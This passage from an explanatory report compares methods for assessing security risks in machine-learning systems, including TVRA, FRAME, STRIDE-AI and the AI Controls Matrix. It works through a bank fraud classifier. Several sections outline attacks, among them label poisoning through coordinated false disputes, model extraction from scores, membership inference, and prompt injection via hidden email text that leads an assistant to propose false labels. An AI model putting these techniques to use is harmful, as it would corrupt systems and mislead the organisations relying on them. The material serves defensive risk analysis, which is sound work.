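The risk score also depends on which attacker the analyst imagines. If the database criminals file the disputes instead of a shopkeeper, the threat level rises from low to severe and the risk from 4 to 6.

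The inputs can also change together. ETSI requires analysts to consider what happens if a vulnerability becomes publicly known, because later attackers then don't have to repeat the discovery. If someone posted instructions for the dispute campaign online, a layman could follow them using public knowledge. The total would drop to 4 and the risk would be critical without any change at the bank.

### What ETSI changes for systems that contain AI

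ETSI's *AI Threat Ontology* (2022), a report by a working group on securing AI, has a clause on extending TVRA to systems that contain AI. The clause covers both parts of the calculation.

The rule for impact is that AI makes no difference if the system has the same purpose with or without it. If adding AI changes the purpose, the impact will very likely change too. The impact is high when a business depends on the AI for a function and the AI causes the failure, but it can stay at low or medium if the business could provide a similar function without AI.

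The bank's hand-written payment rule and its classifier would get the same impact score because both are meant to stop fraud. ETSI's score doesn't account for how long the damage lasts, although ETSI acknowledges elsewhere in the report that the effects of malicious training data are extremely difficult to undo without significant retraining.

TVRA can include it indirectly. It treats repeated attacks as separate single attacks only if the target recovers between them. If the bank needs a month to clean its data and new false disputes arrive every week, the analyst can justify adding a point for repetition, which raises the impact from 2 to 3 and the risk from 4 to 6.

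ETSI writes that an embedded AI "can detrimentally affect" each of the five factors used to rate likelihood. It distinguishes AI that runs part of the business, AI that defends the system and AI that attacks it. But it gives no new points or bands, and no examples of how to rate a poisoning attack, so an analyst can't tell how much worse the factors might get.

A more practical question in the report, meant for business managers, is whether the organisation has a plan to move compromised AI components "to alternative modes of operation". The bank could keep its old payment rule ready and return to it while staff clean the training data. This would limit the damage even if staff never worked out the likelihood.

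The 2025 edition of TVRA repeats parts of the 2022 report in an annex and now lists poisoned data as an example of corrupted information. But its numerical guidance on AI mostly covers attackers who use AI. In addition to the rule on bespoke equipment, ETSI lets analysts assume the highest motivation when an attack is fully automated. For attacks on AI itself, ETSI refers analysts to the ordinary method in a one-paragraph annex. The bank's analyst therefore has to choose all the inputs for the false disputes without worked examples.

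### FRAME's questionnaire and formula

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) presents a scoring method designed specifically for attacks on machine learning. The method is meant for people who know their own system but not the research on attacks. They fill in a questionnaire, and software calculates the scores.

The questionnaire has 33 questions. Eleven cover how much harm particular results would do, such as a wrong output for one chosen input or a copied model. Eighteen cover the conditions an attack depends on, and four cover the type of model, its task, its data and its field. Users first choose one kind of attacker, such as an employee or a customer, and answer with that attacker in mind. ChatGPT can rewrite the questions to suit the system being assessed.

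One question covers what the older forms leave out: "How easy is it for the threat actor to compromise the labeling procedure". Others cover how often the organisation retrains the model, how it checks new training data, and what feedback users receive. For the bank's customers, the answer to the labeling question might be "easy" and the answer to the retraining question "often".

Shapira and colleagues then combine three kinds of information for each attack on a long list.

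An attack's feasibility depends on both its traits and the deployment conditions. The software converts the user's answer about each condition to a number between 0 and 1, then multiplies the numbers for the conditions the attack needs. If an attack needs three conditions that score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the product is 0.2. An attack with more requirements therefore tends to score lower. The software then puts the products on a logarithmic scale and rescales them to run from 0 to 1 across all attacks. If the bank returned only "hold" or "release", every attack that needs probabilities would score 0 and drop out.

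The software estimates an attack's success rate from past research. It searches a dataset of attacks, which the researchers built from academic papers, for experiments on similar systems. If it finds no exact match, it relaxes the criteria and gives looser matches less weight. For example, if close matches succeeded 80% of the time and have a weight of 2, while looser ones succeeded 50% of the time and have a weight of 1, the estimate is (2 × 80 + 1 × 50) / 3 = 70%.

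The last step brings in the harm:

likelihood = feasibility × success rate,

risk = 10 × likelihood × impact, up to a maximum of 10.

The impact grows with the number of harmful results and their severity. For attacks that can happen both digitally and physically, such as with a sticker on a road sign, the software calculates a likelihood for each route and combines the two. Likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.2 give 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6. The software then ranks the attacks, and ChatGPT describes how each of the top five might happen.

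### How well did FRAME do?

Shapira and colleagues tried the method on six systems in use at different organisations, including a malware filter for email, a model that directs traffic in mobile networks, and a model that ranks customer reviews on a shopping website. Developers and researchers who worked with each system filled in the questionnaire, then said whether they agreed that the top attacks were the most serious. Three experts on attacks discussed each result and rated it together.

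The experts rated the rankings 9 out of 10 on average for overall accuracy. They rated the individual attacks in the top five 9.2 for score accuracy and 8.9 for relevance.

The results also differed sensibly between systems. For the review model, the top risk, at 5.984, was an attacker who keeps submitting altered reviews until one ranks highly. For the mobile network, where manipulated devices can supply data for retraining, the top risk, at 7.0, was a backdoor planted through poisoned data. A fixed checklist would have given both systems the same questions in the same order of importance.

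These ratings show that experts found the output convincing, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because agreeing with a plausible list is easier than producing the same one independently. It would have been a stronger test to have the experts rank the attacks before seeing the output and then compare the two lists. The researchers also didn't attack the six systems to see whether high-scoring attacks worked better than low-scoring ones.

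The success rates have their own weaknesses. ChatGPT extracted them from the papers, and a manual check of 50 random records found an average accuracy of 0.8. About 56% of the papers concern computer vision and another 21% cybersecurity, so a score for a bank's fraud classifier would probably rely on papers that match it only loosely. A published success rate also measures only the share of attempts that worked in an experiment, not how often anyone tries the attack on a real bank.

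FRAME therefore mainly estimates the chance that an attack causes harm once it has begun, which is one of the two parts of NIST's likelihood estimate. TVRA also considers whether anyone would be motivated to start an attack, but leaves that judgment to the analyst.

The experts suggested adding a question about how many queries an attack needs, because monitoring may detect an attack that makes many. This would matter for the bank, because a merchant needs far more queries to copy the classifier if the classifier returns only decisions.

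FRAME can also recalculate the ranking after the owner adds a defence. In a demonstration on the review model, the software assumed that adversarial training reduced the success of evasion to 30%. The top score fell from 5.984 to 1.795, below the scores for attacks that slow the system down, which stayed the same. The 30% came from published experiments, so the owner would still have to check whether the defence works as well on that model.

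### Are likelihood scores just guesses?

One objection to both methods is that nobody has recorded enough incidents to estimate how likely these attacks are. Insurers can estimate the probability of a house fire because they have records of many houses and fires, but a bank may never have identified a case of poisoning.

A record without incidents is weak evidence that attacks are rare. If attacks happened at random once a year on average, the chance of three years without one would be e^−3, or about 5%. A bank with no incidents in three years can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one a year. If 100 similar banks pooled three clean years each, they could rule out rates above about one per bank every 100 years. Both calculations assume that the banks would have noticed an attack, but poisoning can look like an ordinary drop in accuracy.

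ETSI concedes part of the objection, writing that there is "no probabilistic means of determining the role of motivation", although it considers motivation essential to the analysis. It also warns that the point system can give the wrong rating for long-term risks, and provides a separate test. Analysts add together the time an asset must stay secure, the time needed to replace its protection and the time needed to develop trust in the replacement. If the total exceeds the time an attacker needs to break the protection, the risk is critical regardless of its point score.

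This test makes sense for encryption that future quantum computers might break, which is the case ETSI has in mind. It doesn't help the bank set priorities because, applied literally, it rates both attacks in the example as critical. Each attack takes a month, while the customer database must stay confidential for years and the bank may use the same training data for just as long.

The bank doesn't need an exact probability to decide what to do first. If one attack has a yearly chance of somewhere between 10% and 30%, and another between 1% and 3%, the first is more likely even though both estimates are vague. Likewise, in the TVRA example, database theft scores 9 and false disputes score 4. A one-step change can lower the theft score to 6 or raise the disputes score to 6, so even if the analyst is wrong by a step about both, the disputes at most tie with the theft.

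But a ranking is reliable only where the gaps between scores are larger than the errors in them. In FRAME's list for the review model, the first two attacks score 5.984 and 5.593, and the next three score 2.849, 2.737 and 2.682. The owner can reasonably deal with the first two before the others. The order of the last three means nothing, because the success rates come from results on other people's models and those results were extracted imperfectly.

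A ranking also isn't enough to decide which risks to act on. Knowing that theft ranks above false disputes is enough for the bank to decide which to work on first, but not whether to pay staff to recheck disputes at all. For that, the bank needs to know whether the risk of false disputes is minor or critical, and a single step made the difference between the two.

The bank could replace some of the guesses with measurements. It could add simulated false disputes to a copy of its training data, retrain the classifier and count how many disputes it takes before the classifier starts holding genuine payments to one shop. A layman could file five in a week, but if the attack takes 5,000, the shopkeeper would need many more accomplices. The experiment would also show how many payments the bank would wrongly hold, which helps to set the impact. It can't measure how many shopkeepers want to try,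 so the analyst should report the risk as a range and state which assumption about the attacker produces each end.

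## How have questionnaires been rewritten for machine learning?

The bank can't score a threat that isn't on its list, and conventional forms omit most machine-learning threats. There are three main ways to add them. Auditors can extend a list of controls they already use. Analysts can work out how each of a system's assets, such as its labels and weights, could fail. Or they can take a published analysis of a generic machine-learning system and pick out the risks that apply to their own.

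### Microsoft's additions to ISO/IEC 27001

When Microsoft surveyed 28 businesses, 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Microsoft didn't want to give them another framework, so it built its assessment by adapting controls from the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 to the steps of building and running a model. Organisations should have a working security programme before using the assessment.

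The assessment has 16 controls, ranging from data collection to recovery after an incident. Each has a threat statement, which describes what could happen without the control, and guidance on how to apply it. For example, one control is to collect data from trusted sources and keep a list of them. The matching threat is that untrusted sources supply data that harms the model. The guidance includes recording where data came from and not automatically trusting the running model's inputs when developers reuse them for training.

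These are statements, so an assessor has to turn them into questions, such as "Which of your data sources do you trust, and who approved the others?" This question is useful because the bank would find it awkward to answer. The bank can list the data company as a trusted source, but it can't realistically list every customer who might dispute a payment. Managers would have to approve the disputes as an untrusted source and document the decision, and somebody would probably ask what the bank does about false disputes.

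Other controls keep the old assumption that attackers lack permission. The threat listed under data access is "Datasets are altered without authorization", and the remedy is a cryptographic hash, which would not detect labels that were false from the start. None of the 16 controls limits queries to a model, although Microsoft mentions rate limits in a general remark about likelihood. The wording also needs editing in places. For example, the first piece of guidance on security testing, that acceptance criteria "haven't been defined and documented", describes a problem instead of giving advice.

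Organisations rate the severity of each missing control themselves. Microsoft suggests "critical" for models trained on data that falls under the payment-card industry's rules, which could include the bank's classifier. It also supplies a sample rating of five attacks:

| Attack | Likelihood | Impact | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | High | Low | High |
| Evasion | High | Medium | High |
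| Membership inference | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Inversion | Medium | High | Medium |
| Poisoning | Low | High | Low |

The ratings are only a starting point. Microsoft recommends that security architects, machine-learning engineers and specialists in attacking AI systems meet to draw up their own. The bank would have to change at least two rows. Poisoning may be unlikely when a company generates all its training data, but any of the bank's customers can file a false dispute. Extraction may do little harm when a model recommends films, but a copy of the bank's fraud classifier would make the classifier easier to evade.

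The company has separate questions for engineers who carry out threat modelling. *Security Threat Modeling for AI-Based System Architecture* (Marchal, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) quotes several, including "What is the impact of your model being copied/stolen?" Another is about what it would take to make a model return a result that causes a service to turn away legitimate users. This is close to the case of the shopkeeper who wants the bank to hold his competitor's payments. An engineer might not know of any way to do this, but would still have to consider the possibility in order to answer.

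### From the cloud questionnaire to the AI-CAIQ

The Cloud Security Alliance extended its list of cloud controls into the AI Controls Matrix, which it first published in 2025 and updated to version 1.1 in June 2026. The new version has 247 control objectives, up from 243, in 18 domains (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). It includes the existing cloud controls and adds a Model Security domain, with 13 controls on subjects such as poisoning, prompt injection and the protection of weights.

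One of the 13 covers secure serialisation, which means safely saving a model to a file and loading it again. A supplier that follows it should have an answer to the question about Pickle files. Some other domains also contain AI controls, for example on whether the training data is relevant and whether the organisation has rehearsed its response to an AI incident.

Much of the matrix is conventional. Bregkou compares it with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that leaves general IT security to other standards. She finds no counterpart in AIUC-1 for 104 of the 247 controls, and 97 of those concern ordinary matters such as buildings, staff and business continuity. At least 39% of the matrix could therefore appear in a questionnaire that doesn't cover AI. The bank needs those controls too, but if its purchasing department only counts the "yes" answers, a supplier could answer "no" to all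 13 model-security controls and still score about 95%.

A more careful buyer can filter the list. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's web page *AI Controls Matrix*, the spreadsheet for the first version labels every control by its type, who is responsible for it, which part of the system it concerns, the relevant stage in a language model's life cycle, and the category of threat. An analyst worried about poisoning can start with the controls under that threat.

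The AI-CAIQ is the matrix's supplier questionnaire and extends the general CAIQ for cloud providers. It now has 320 questions, which suppliers can use to assess themselves or outside assessors can use to assess them. The questions are based on the matrix's controls. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) gives "Implement model integrity checks" as an example of a control.

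A supplier could truthfully claim to meet that control by comparing file hashes, which wouldn't reveal a backdoor introduced during training. The bank should also ask what the checks look for and which changes they would miss. Oracle's answers show the same problem, because they rely on ordinary patches to deal with poisoning and extraction. Naming a threat on a form makes the supplier respond to it, but the supplier can still answer with a conventional control that doesn't fit the threat.

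### STRIDE-AI: from failures to threats

*STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021) starts from what could go wrong with each asset, rather than from a list of controls as an auditor might. Mauri and Damiani wrote the method for security staff who have to assess machine learning without being experts in it.

The method borrows from failure-mode analysis, in which engineers list how each part of a product could fail and what would happen if it did. The analyst identifies the assets at each stage of a model's life, in six categories: data, models, people, processes, tools and artefacts. The analyst then works out how each asset could fail, by accident or on purpose.

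This can reveal assets that a conventional analyst might overlook. Developers use validation data, for example, to decide when to stop training, because rising errors on it suggest that the model has begun to memorise its training examples. Mauri and Damiani warn that changing a single validation example may end training too early, a threat that someone who protected only the training data would miss.

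The analyst next decides which security properties the failures would violate, and so which of the six STRIDE threats apply. Mauri and Damiani redefine the properties for machine learning:

| Property | Meaning for machine learning | STRIDE threat |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Anyone can verify that an output came from the model | Spoofing |
| Integrity | Unauthorised outsiders cannot change or add to information in the model's life cycle | Tampering |
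| Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced an output | Repudiation |
| Confidentiality | Using the model reveals nothing except its input and output | Information disclosure |
| Availability | The model gives useful outputs, clearly different from random noise | Denial of service |
| Authorisation | Only authorised parties can submit inputs and receive outputs | Elevation of privilege |

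The new definition of availability is an improvement. Under it, the bank's classifier would count as unavailable if poisoning made it guess at random, even though a conventional monitor would report that the server was running normally.

Mauri and Damiani make confidentiality more precise with a thought experiment. Take a training set f that contains a record e, and replace e with a random record r. Train one model on f and another on

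f − {e} + {r}.

Confidentiality holds if observing the first model reveals no more about e than observing the second. A merchant who carried out a successful membership inference attack would violate this condition without reading any file. The condition is similar to differential privacy, but Mauri and Damiani set no numerical limit such as K, so the analyst has to decide how much leakage is acceptable.

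### STRIDE-AI applied to the bank's dispute labels

The training procedure uses the bank's dispute labels to identify which payments were fraudulent. STRIDE-AI classifies these labels as labelled data, which can fail in three ways: too many examples are missing, too many spurious ones are added, or too many labels change. Each failure can happen at the bank by accident or through an attack.

| Failure | By accident | Through an attack |
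|---|---|---|
| Missing examples | The bank leaves out disputes that arrive after the weekly deadline | An intruder deletes disputes about one merchant |
| Spurious examples | A software fault records some disputes twice | The shopkeeper's accomplices buy from his competitor and dispute the payments |
| Wrong labels | A customer forgets a purchase and disputes it | Hidden text in an email makes the assistant propose "fraud", and staff accept it |

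Mauri and Damiani list authenticity and integrity as the properties that labelled data needs, so the analyst looks for spoofing and tampering. Spoofing could mean that a criminal logs in to a customer's account and files disputes in her name, or that a program poses as the assistant and sends its own proposed labels to the training database. Tampering covers adding false entries and changing labels.

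Mauri and Damiani's definition of integrity covers changes and additions by "unauthorized third parties", but the shopkeeper's accomplices are customers, who are allowed to file disputes. An analyst who applies the definition strictly could remove the attack from the list of threats. The failure table still includes it, because an example can be spurious no matter who added it. The bank should therefore keep the table and use the STRIDE categories only to look for further threats.

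The analyst then draws a threat tree, which shows the conditions an attacker has to meet. Mauri and Damiani demonstrate this on a system that predicts equipment failures for a solar-energy company. Their tree for tampering with the training data has two main branches, adding false readings and changing the labels of genuine ones. Devices at the power stations sign each reading, so an outsider can't add false readings, and the analyst can delete the first branch. The second branch stays because the company attaches the labels after the devices have signed the data.

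The bank can't delete either branch. If its payment system signed every payment, outsiders could no longer insert invented ones, but the accomplices make real purchases, which would get valid signatures. The label arrives later, and signing it would prove only who filed the dispute.

Finally, the analyst sets priorities with DREAD, an older scoring method. It has five factors, each rated from 1 to 10: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users, and discoverability (how easily an attacker could find the weakness). In the solar study, tampering scored

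(7 + 2 + 6 + 2 + 5) / 5 = 4.4

and spoofing scored 4.0, both a medium risk. For the false disputes, the bank's analyst might choose 5, 8, 7, 4 and 6, an average of 6.0. A colleague who thinks that the shopkeeper would need dozens of accomplices might lower reproducibility to 4 and exploitability to 3, and the score would drop to 4.4. Mauri and Damiani acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and can be inconsistent, and use DREAD only for a quick first assessment.

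STRIDE-AI gives the bank a good list of threats but no controls. In 2021, Mauri and Damiani knew of no control framework designed for machine-learning models. They proposed distributed ledgers, which are shared records that no single participant can secretly alter. A ledger would prove which customer disputed a payment and when, but not whether the payment was fraudulent. The bank would benefit more from rechecking a sample of disputes or limiting how many disputes one group of customers can add to the training data. It can now find other controls in the AI Controls Matrix.

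### What an attacker can do to an asset

In STRIDE-AI, the analyst works out how an asset could fail. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel propose recording what an attacker can do to the asset. They object that existing frameworks start from one attack at a time, so the analyst has to work out how each step of the attack would happen in the product, and repeat the work when somebody publishes a new attack.

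The rewritten questionnaires reverse the order of analysis by starting with vulnerabilities instead of attacks. For each vulnerability that the organisation already knows about, the analyst records which assets it affects and which of nine capabilities it gives an attacker. Four of these capabilities are ways of reading an asset, four are ways of changing it, and the ninth is withholding it from its users. The analyst can then look up the capabilities that a new attack needs and compare them with the record.

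Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues distinguish eight types of asset. The table gives examples from the bank.

| Asset type | Example at the bank | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Payments and customers' emails | Carrying out evasion or prompt injection |
| Outputs | "Hold" or "release" | Seeing whether an altered payment gets through |
| Output details | The exact fraud probability | Calculating the weights |
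| Datasets | Payments with their labels | Poisoning, or learning about customers |
| Model parameters | The classifier's weights | Making an exact copy |
| Validation criteria | The accuracy a new version must reach | Getting a poisoned version approved |
| Validation results | A report on frauds that the classifier misses | Choosing which kind of fraud to commit |
| Hyperparameters | Settings for the training procedure | Weakening the next version |

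Listing outputs separately from output details is helpful, because the bank might have good reasons to give merchants a decision but not a probability. Validation results should also have their own row, because a company that guards its customer database closely may still email a test report to twenty people, even though a fraudster could use the report to find the model's weak points.

Capabilities usually weaken as they pass from one asset to the next. Suppose a dishonest merchant supplies records to the company that sells the bank its data, and the company inspects them by hand. The merchant can make only limited changes to his own records, because obvious ones wouldn't pass inspection. He can't read or change other merchants' records, so he can only "contribute" to the dataset as a whole. He has some indirect influence over the classifier the bank trains on it. The bank doesn't know about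 the inspection, but it can record the assumption that unknown merchants can contribute, and check its defences against every attack that requires no more than that.

The weak point is the starting list of vulnerabilities. The bank's customer dispute form works as designed, so the analyst might not list it as a vulnerability, and would then never reach the question of who can contribute to the labels. STRIDE-AI does better here because the analyst examines the labels whether or not anyone has found a way to attack them.

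### A tool and its seven test users

Both methods require a lot of manual work. Von der Assen and colleagues automated part of it in ThreatFinderAI, the tool that suggests threats based on a diagram. The user first names the most important asset and security goal, then draws the system with a library of 72 AI-related symbols. After the user chooses the relevant threats, the tool suggests controls and can estimate the financial loss.

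To test the tool, four experts first analysed a platform for sharing clinical data and training models on it. Two specialised in conventional security, one in AI security and one in data science. They worked without the tool and identified 44 threats. Seven other people, none of whom reported any knowledge of cybersecurity, then watched a video tutorial, read about the platform and used the tool to analyse it. The experts judged the results.

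| Participant's background | Knowledge of AI | Found every relevant threat | Usability score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data science | Practical | Yes | 55 |
| Data science | Practical | Yes | 70 |
| Software systems | Theoretical | Yes | 85 |
| Software systems | Theoretical | No | 52.5 |
| Information systems | Little or none | No | 52.5 |
| Pharmacy | Little or none | Yes | 75 |
| Law | Little or none | No | 45 |

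Four of the seven participants found every threat the experts considered relevant, including a pharmacist who had trouble identifying the assets. That is encouraging for organisations without an AI security specialist. Three participants did not, so von der Assen and colleagues overstate the result when they write in summary that participants "effectively identified all potential threats". With so few people, the success rate among similar users could plausibly be from about 18% to 90%.

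The design also makes it hard to credit the tool, because nobody attempted the task without it. The tool's catalogue contains 96 threats, including all 44 that the experts found, so a participant who accepted every suggestion would also have found them all. Von der Assen and colleagues mention that users still have to discard less relevant threats, but they don't report how many irrelevant ones each participant kept. At the bank, a list of 96 threats with no priorities might be little more useful than no list.

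They also tried the tool at a law firm that was considering a language model to draft objection letters, and the filters worked well there. The tool identified ten assets, four of which mattered for confidentiality, and suggested six threats to customers' data. Excluding threats from the development stage left three. One was the already familiar threat of theft from the firm's existing customer database. The other two were that prompts could leak client information and that the letters could contain sensitive or copyrighted text.

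The financial estimates are harder to accept. For lost customers, the inputs were between zero and five incidents in ten years, each costing 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs. Multiplying the midpoints gives 2.5 × 300,000 = 750,000 francs, but the tool's middle estimate was about 1.8 million. Von der Assen and colleagues don't explain the difference, though they acknowledge that nobody can prove such estimates correct because there is too little data on AI risks.

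### The Berryville list of 78 risks

An organisation can avoid most of the preparatory work if someone has already analysed a similar system. McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) divided a generic machine-learning system into nine components and identified 78 risks in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, published through the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. The components cover raw data in the world, the assembled datasets, the learning algorithm and its evaluation, and the finished model with its inputs and outputs. Users match their own system to these components and consider the risks listed for each.

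Some of the risks McGraw and colleagues list are attacks, and others are mistakes by well-meaning engineers. Their ten most important risks include both adversarial examples (the inputs used for evasion) and results that nobody can reproduce. They consider it appropriate to include both because they think an unreliable system can't be secure.

Many entries contain questions or prompts that the bank could use directly. Under data poisoning, for instance, engineers should estimate how much of the training data an attacker could control. The shopkeeper's campaign also resembles another of the top ten, online manipulation, in which an attacker gradually misleads a system that keeps learning while in use. McGraw and colleagues call this attack subtle and reasonably easy to carry out.

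A less obvious entry concerns feedback loops, in which a model's outputs later become its inputs. The entry mentions a rumour that Google Translate once learned from web pages it had translated itself. The bank has two such loops. The classifier's decisions affect which payments customers can dispute, and the assistant's proposed labels become training data for the classifier. An attacker can exploit both loops, but an analyst looking only for attackers might not have noted either.

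Adam Shostack reviewed the list in *Threat Model Thursday*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He welcomed it but found it hard to use. Several risks overlap, such as data confidentiality and data storage, and the list mixes things an attacker could do with faults and consequences. He expected working through the 78 risks to take much longer than a STRIDE session, and concluded that the list was "an analysis, rather than an analytic tool".

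Because the entries overlap, an analyst who misses the false disputes under data poisoning may still notice them under untrustworthy data or online manipulation. But the overlap also makes the list unsuitable for counting or scoring threats, because one threat could appear three times. Shostack suspected that machine-learning security specialists would find the list easier to use than engineers or ordinary security staff would, and said this could be tested.

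### F-Secure's questions for managers and data scientists

One person can rarely answer all the questions in these methods. Patel (2021), in *A security self-assessment questionnaire for machine learning-based systems*, gives three reasons: few people know about attacks on machine learning, little is known about how attackers reach a model inside a larger system, and experts in both security and machine learning are scarce. The Finnish security company F-Secure therefore wrote three questionnaires for people in different jobs.

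The first, on risk and impact, is for senior managers and legal or risk specialists. The second is for data scientists and engineers, and covers weaknesses at five stages, from design to everyday use. The third, on defences, is for people who know security well and know something about how the organisation runs its models. F-Secure assumed that ordinary security measures were already in place and left them out.

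The managers' form, *Risk and Impact Assessments*, has 15 questions, and the form on defences, *Security of the Machine Learning System*, has 16. The table lists six of these questions in shortened form, each with a suggested person at the bank who would know the answer.

| Question | Form | Who would know |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model's business value depend on keeping it secret? | Managers | The head of fraud prevention |
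| What could suffer if the model's decisions got worse? | Managers | The head of fraud prevention, with a lawyer |
| Can the model reveal sensitive training data? | Managers | A data scientist who has tested it |
| Do you remove abnormal data and inconsistent labels before training? | Defences | A data scientist |
| Can you limit queries to the model? | Defences | The engineer who runs the scoring interface |
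| Do you have a fallback plan for errors, and a procedure to trigger it? | Defences | The engineer, and the manager who would give the order |

The division mostly makes sense. A data scientist can measure how many queries it takes to copy the classifier but may not know what a copy would cost the bank. A manager may know the cost but not whether the interface returns exact probabilities. But the question about sensitive training data seems to be on the wrong form, because a manager can't answer it without asking someone to attempt membership inference or recover text from the model.

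The first question on both forms is whether the organisation has analysed the threats to its machine-learning system. Repeating the question is useful if somebody compares the answers. If the manager ticks "yes" but the data scientist has never heard of the analysis, the bank has probably analysed only its conventional software.

The question about abnormal data shows why even a well-chosen respondent needs room to explain. Fraud is itself abnormal, so a data scientist who filters out every unusual payment may delete the first examples of a new kind of fraud. The filter would also miss the shopkeeper's accomplices, because their purchases are ordinary. A plain "yes" could therefore describe a filter that makes the classifier worse and doesn't stop the attack. Patel warns that reducing exposure to one attack can leave a system open to another, or reduce its performance.

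Marchal and colleagues describe these questionnaires, by then under the name WithSecure, as more comprehensive than Microsoft's threat-modelling questions. Patel co-wrote the report, so this isn't an independent judgement. Marchal and colleagues also found that the frameworks for machine-learning security were inconsistent with one another and hard to apply, and that they still required considerable knowledge of the subject.

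The bank can't answer some questions itself. For example, only the publisher of the assistant's language model knows what text the model was trained on. The Cloud Security Alliance accounts for this with separate guidance for five roles, including model providers, application providers and customers. If the bank assigned every question to one of these roles before sending out the forms, it would see which questions weren't going to anyone.

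F-Secure's intended respondents also don't include the staff who handle disputes, so the bank would have to add them. These staff know whether anyone reads a customer's email before accepting the assistant's label, and how often the same few customers complain about the same shop.

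## How do standards bodies classify machine-learning threats?

The bank's suppliers, auditors and engineers may use different words for the same attack. If a merchant reconstructs the fraud classifier from its scores, the attack is "extraction" in Microsoft's ratings, "model stealing" in an international standard and "model theft" in a popular open catalogue. When a supplier writes that it has tested for model theft, the bank can't tell whether the supplier tried to copy the model through queries or only checked who could open the model file.

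ETSI adds machine learning to its existing threat tree, NIST sorts attacks by what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and ISO/IEC describes the threats one by one. Although these classifications are meant to give everyone the same list of threats, an assessor may find different threats depending on which classification the bank uses.

### ETSI's threat tree

TVRA arranges its threat categories in a tree. For example, forgery is a kind of manipulation, which is a kind of threat. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology* (2022) fits attacks on machine learning into the existing branches. It classifies data poisoning as information corruption and incomplete data as information loss, both of which are kinds of manipulation.

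This lets analysts who already use TVRA rate data poisoning without a new form. It also fits ETSI's broad definition of integrity, which a false dispute violates even though the customer was entitled to file it.

The drawback is that the information corruption branch also covers very different damage, such as an intruder altering a file. Hashes and signatures protect well against that, but an analyst who finds poisoning in the same branch may also choose them for the false disputes, where they don't work.

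ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025) keeps the tree but warns that data poisoning is hard to identify clearly and can introduce a bias that the original data didn't have. It also warns that attackers may make data incomplete in ways that don't exist in conventional systems. At the bank, information loss would normally mean that somebody deleted records, but a gang whose accomplices never dispute its fraudulent payments also leaves the training data incomplete, without deleting anything.

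Model extraction has no obvious place in the tree. Interception comes closest, because the attacker obtains confidential information. But the merchant only reads scores that the bank sent him, so he hasn't intercepted anything.

### What an ontology adds to a tree

A tree has only one kind of relationship, "is a", which can't easily express several things that ETSI names. In a composite attack, for example, the attacker intercepts data to impersonate an authorised user, then uses the false identity to corrupt other data. The tree puts interception, masquerade and corruption in separate places and doesn't show that one can lead to another. Side-channel attacks, which use a by-product of a system's operation such as its response time, are also hard to express. A tree can't show one-sided trust either. ETSI's example is that a pupil is expected to trust a teacher, but not the other way round.

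In information science, an ontology is a description of a field that lists its concepts, their properties and the relationships between them. The relationships can be of any kind. The usual format is a short statement with a subject, a predicate and an object, such as "threat agent enacts threat". It also works in reverse, as "threat is enacted by threat agent". The shopkeeper's campaign against his competitor would look like this:

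| Subject | Predicate | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | recruits | Customers |
| Customer | files | False dispute |
| False dispute | becomes | Training label |
| Training label | modifies | Classifier |
| Classifier | holds | Competitor's payments |

An analyst or a program can follow these statements backwards from the classifier. Training labels modify the classifier, and at the bank, the assistant's proposals can become training labels if staff accept them. Customers' emails influence those proposals, and anyone can send an email. By following this chain, the analyst finds the hidden-instruction attack without having heard of prompt injection, whereas a search of the tree would have ended at "information corruption".

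Threats can also have attributes. In ETSI's example, ransomware belongs to the class "threat" and the subclass "denial of service", and has the attribute "file encryption". The bank could give every threat an attribute stating whether the attacker needs unauthorised access. Searching for threats that don't require it would find the ones that access control can't stop.

But an ontology helps only if somebody has written down the right statements, and ETSI admits that most ontologies are incomplete because they cover one field. In its example, an ontology of plants relates potatoes to tomatoes but leaves out poutine, which belongs in an ontology of food. The bank has the same problem with a dispute, which the disputes department sees as a complaint to settle and the data scientists see as a label. The important statement is that the complaint becomes a label, but neither department would record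 that in its ordinary work.

The statements also don't record how strong a relationship is. "False dispute becomes training label" is true whether the shopkeeper needs five disputes or 5,000. ETSI does compare an ontology to a linear equation,

Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ + µ,

where Y is the subject to explain, the X's are the relevant concepts, each β is the strength of a relationship, and µ stands for whatever nobody has identified. This is only an illustration. ETSI gives no way to measure a β for "recruits" or "files", and the bank would have to get any such number from an experiment like retraining the classifier with simulated disputes. The µ is a useful reminder, though, that an ontology always leaves something out.

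In a 2022 report, ETSI "strongly recommended" rewriting its TVRA standard as an ontology, but said the report wasn't meant to do this. The bank's analyst would therefore have to write most of the statements herself.

The 2025 edition is a technical specification, so unlike the 2022 report, it can contain requirements. It says analysts "shall" consider AI in connection with threat agents, attacks, weaknesses and vulnerabilities. It omits the earlier clause on risk scoring. One sentence still refers readers to clause 5 for risk management, but clause 5 now covers the threat landscape. ETSI's security requirements for AI systems are in a separate standard, EN 304 223.

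### What attackers want, and who they are

The tree isn't ETSI's only way of sorting attacks. Both editions also group them by what the attacker tries to make the model do:

- **Do the wrong thing.** The attacker controls an input but not the model, as in evasion.
- **Learn the wrong thing.** The attacker controls some of the data or the model itself, as in poisoning.
- **Reveal the wrong thing.** The attacker wants the model, its training data, or the answer to whether a record was in that data.

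This classification includes model extraction, under "reveal". ETSI adds that an attacker may steal a model to prepare for evasion or poisoning, which is why a copy of the bank's classifier is dangerous.

ETSI also distinguishes five kinds of participant in a machine-learning system. The table fills them in for the bank.

| ETSI's role | At the bank |
|---|---|
| Data owner | The bank itself |
| System or model provider | The publisher of the assistant's language model, and the bank's own developers |
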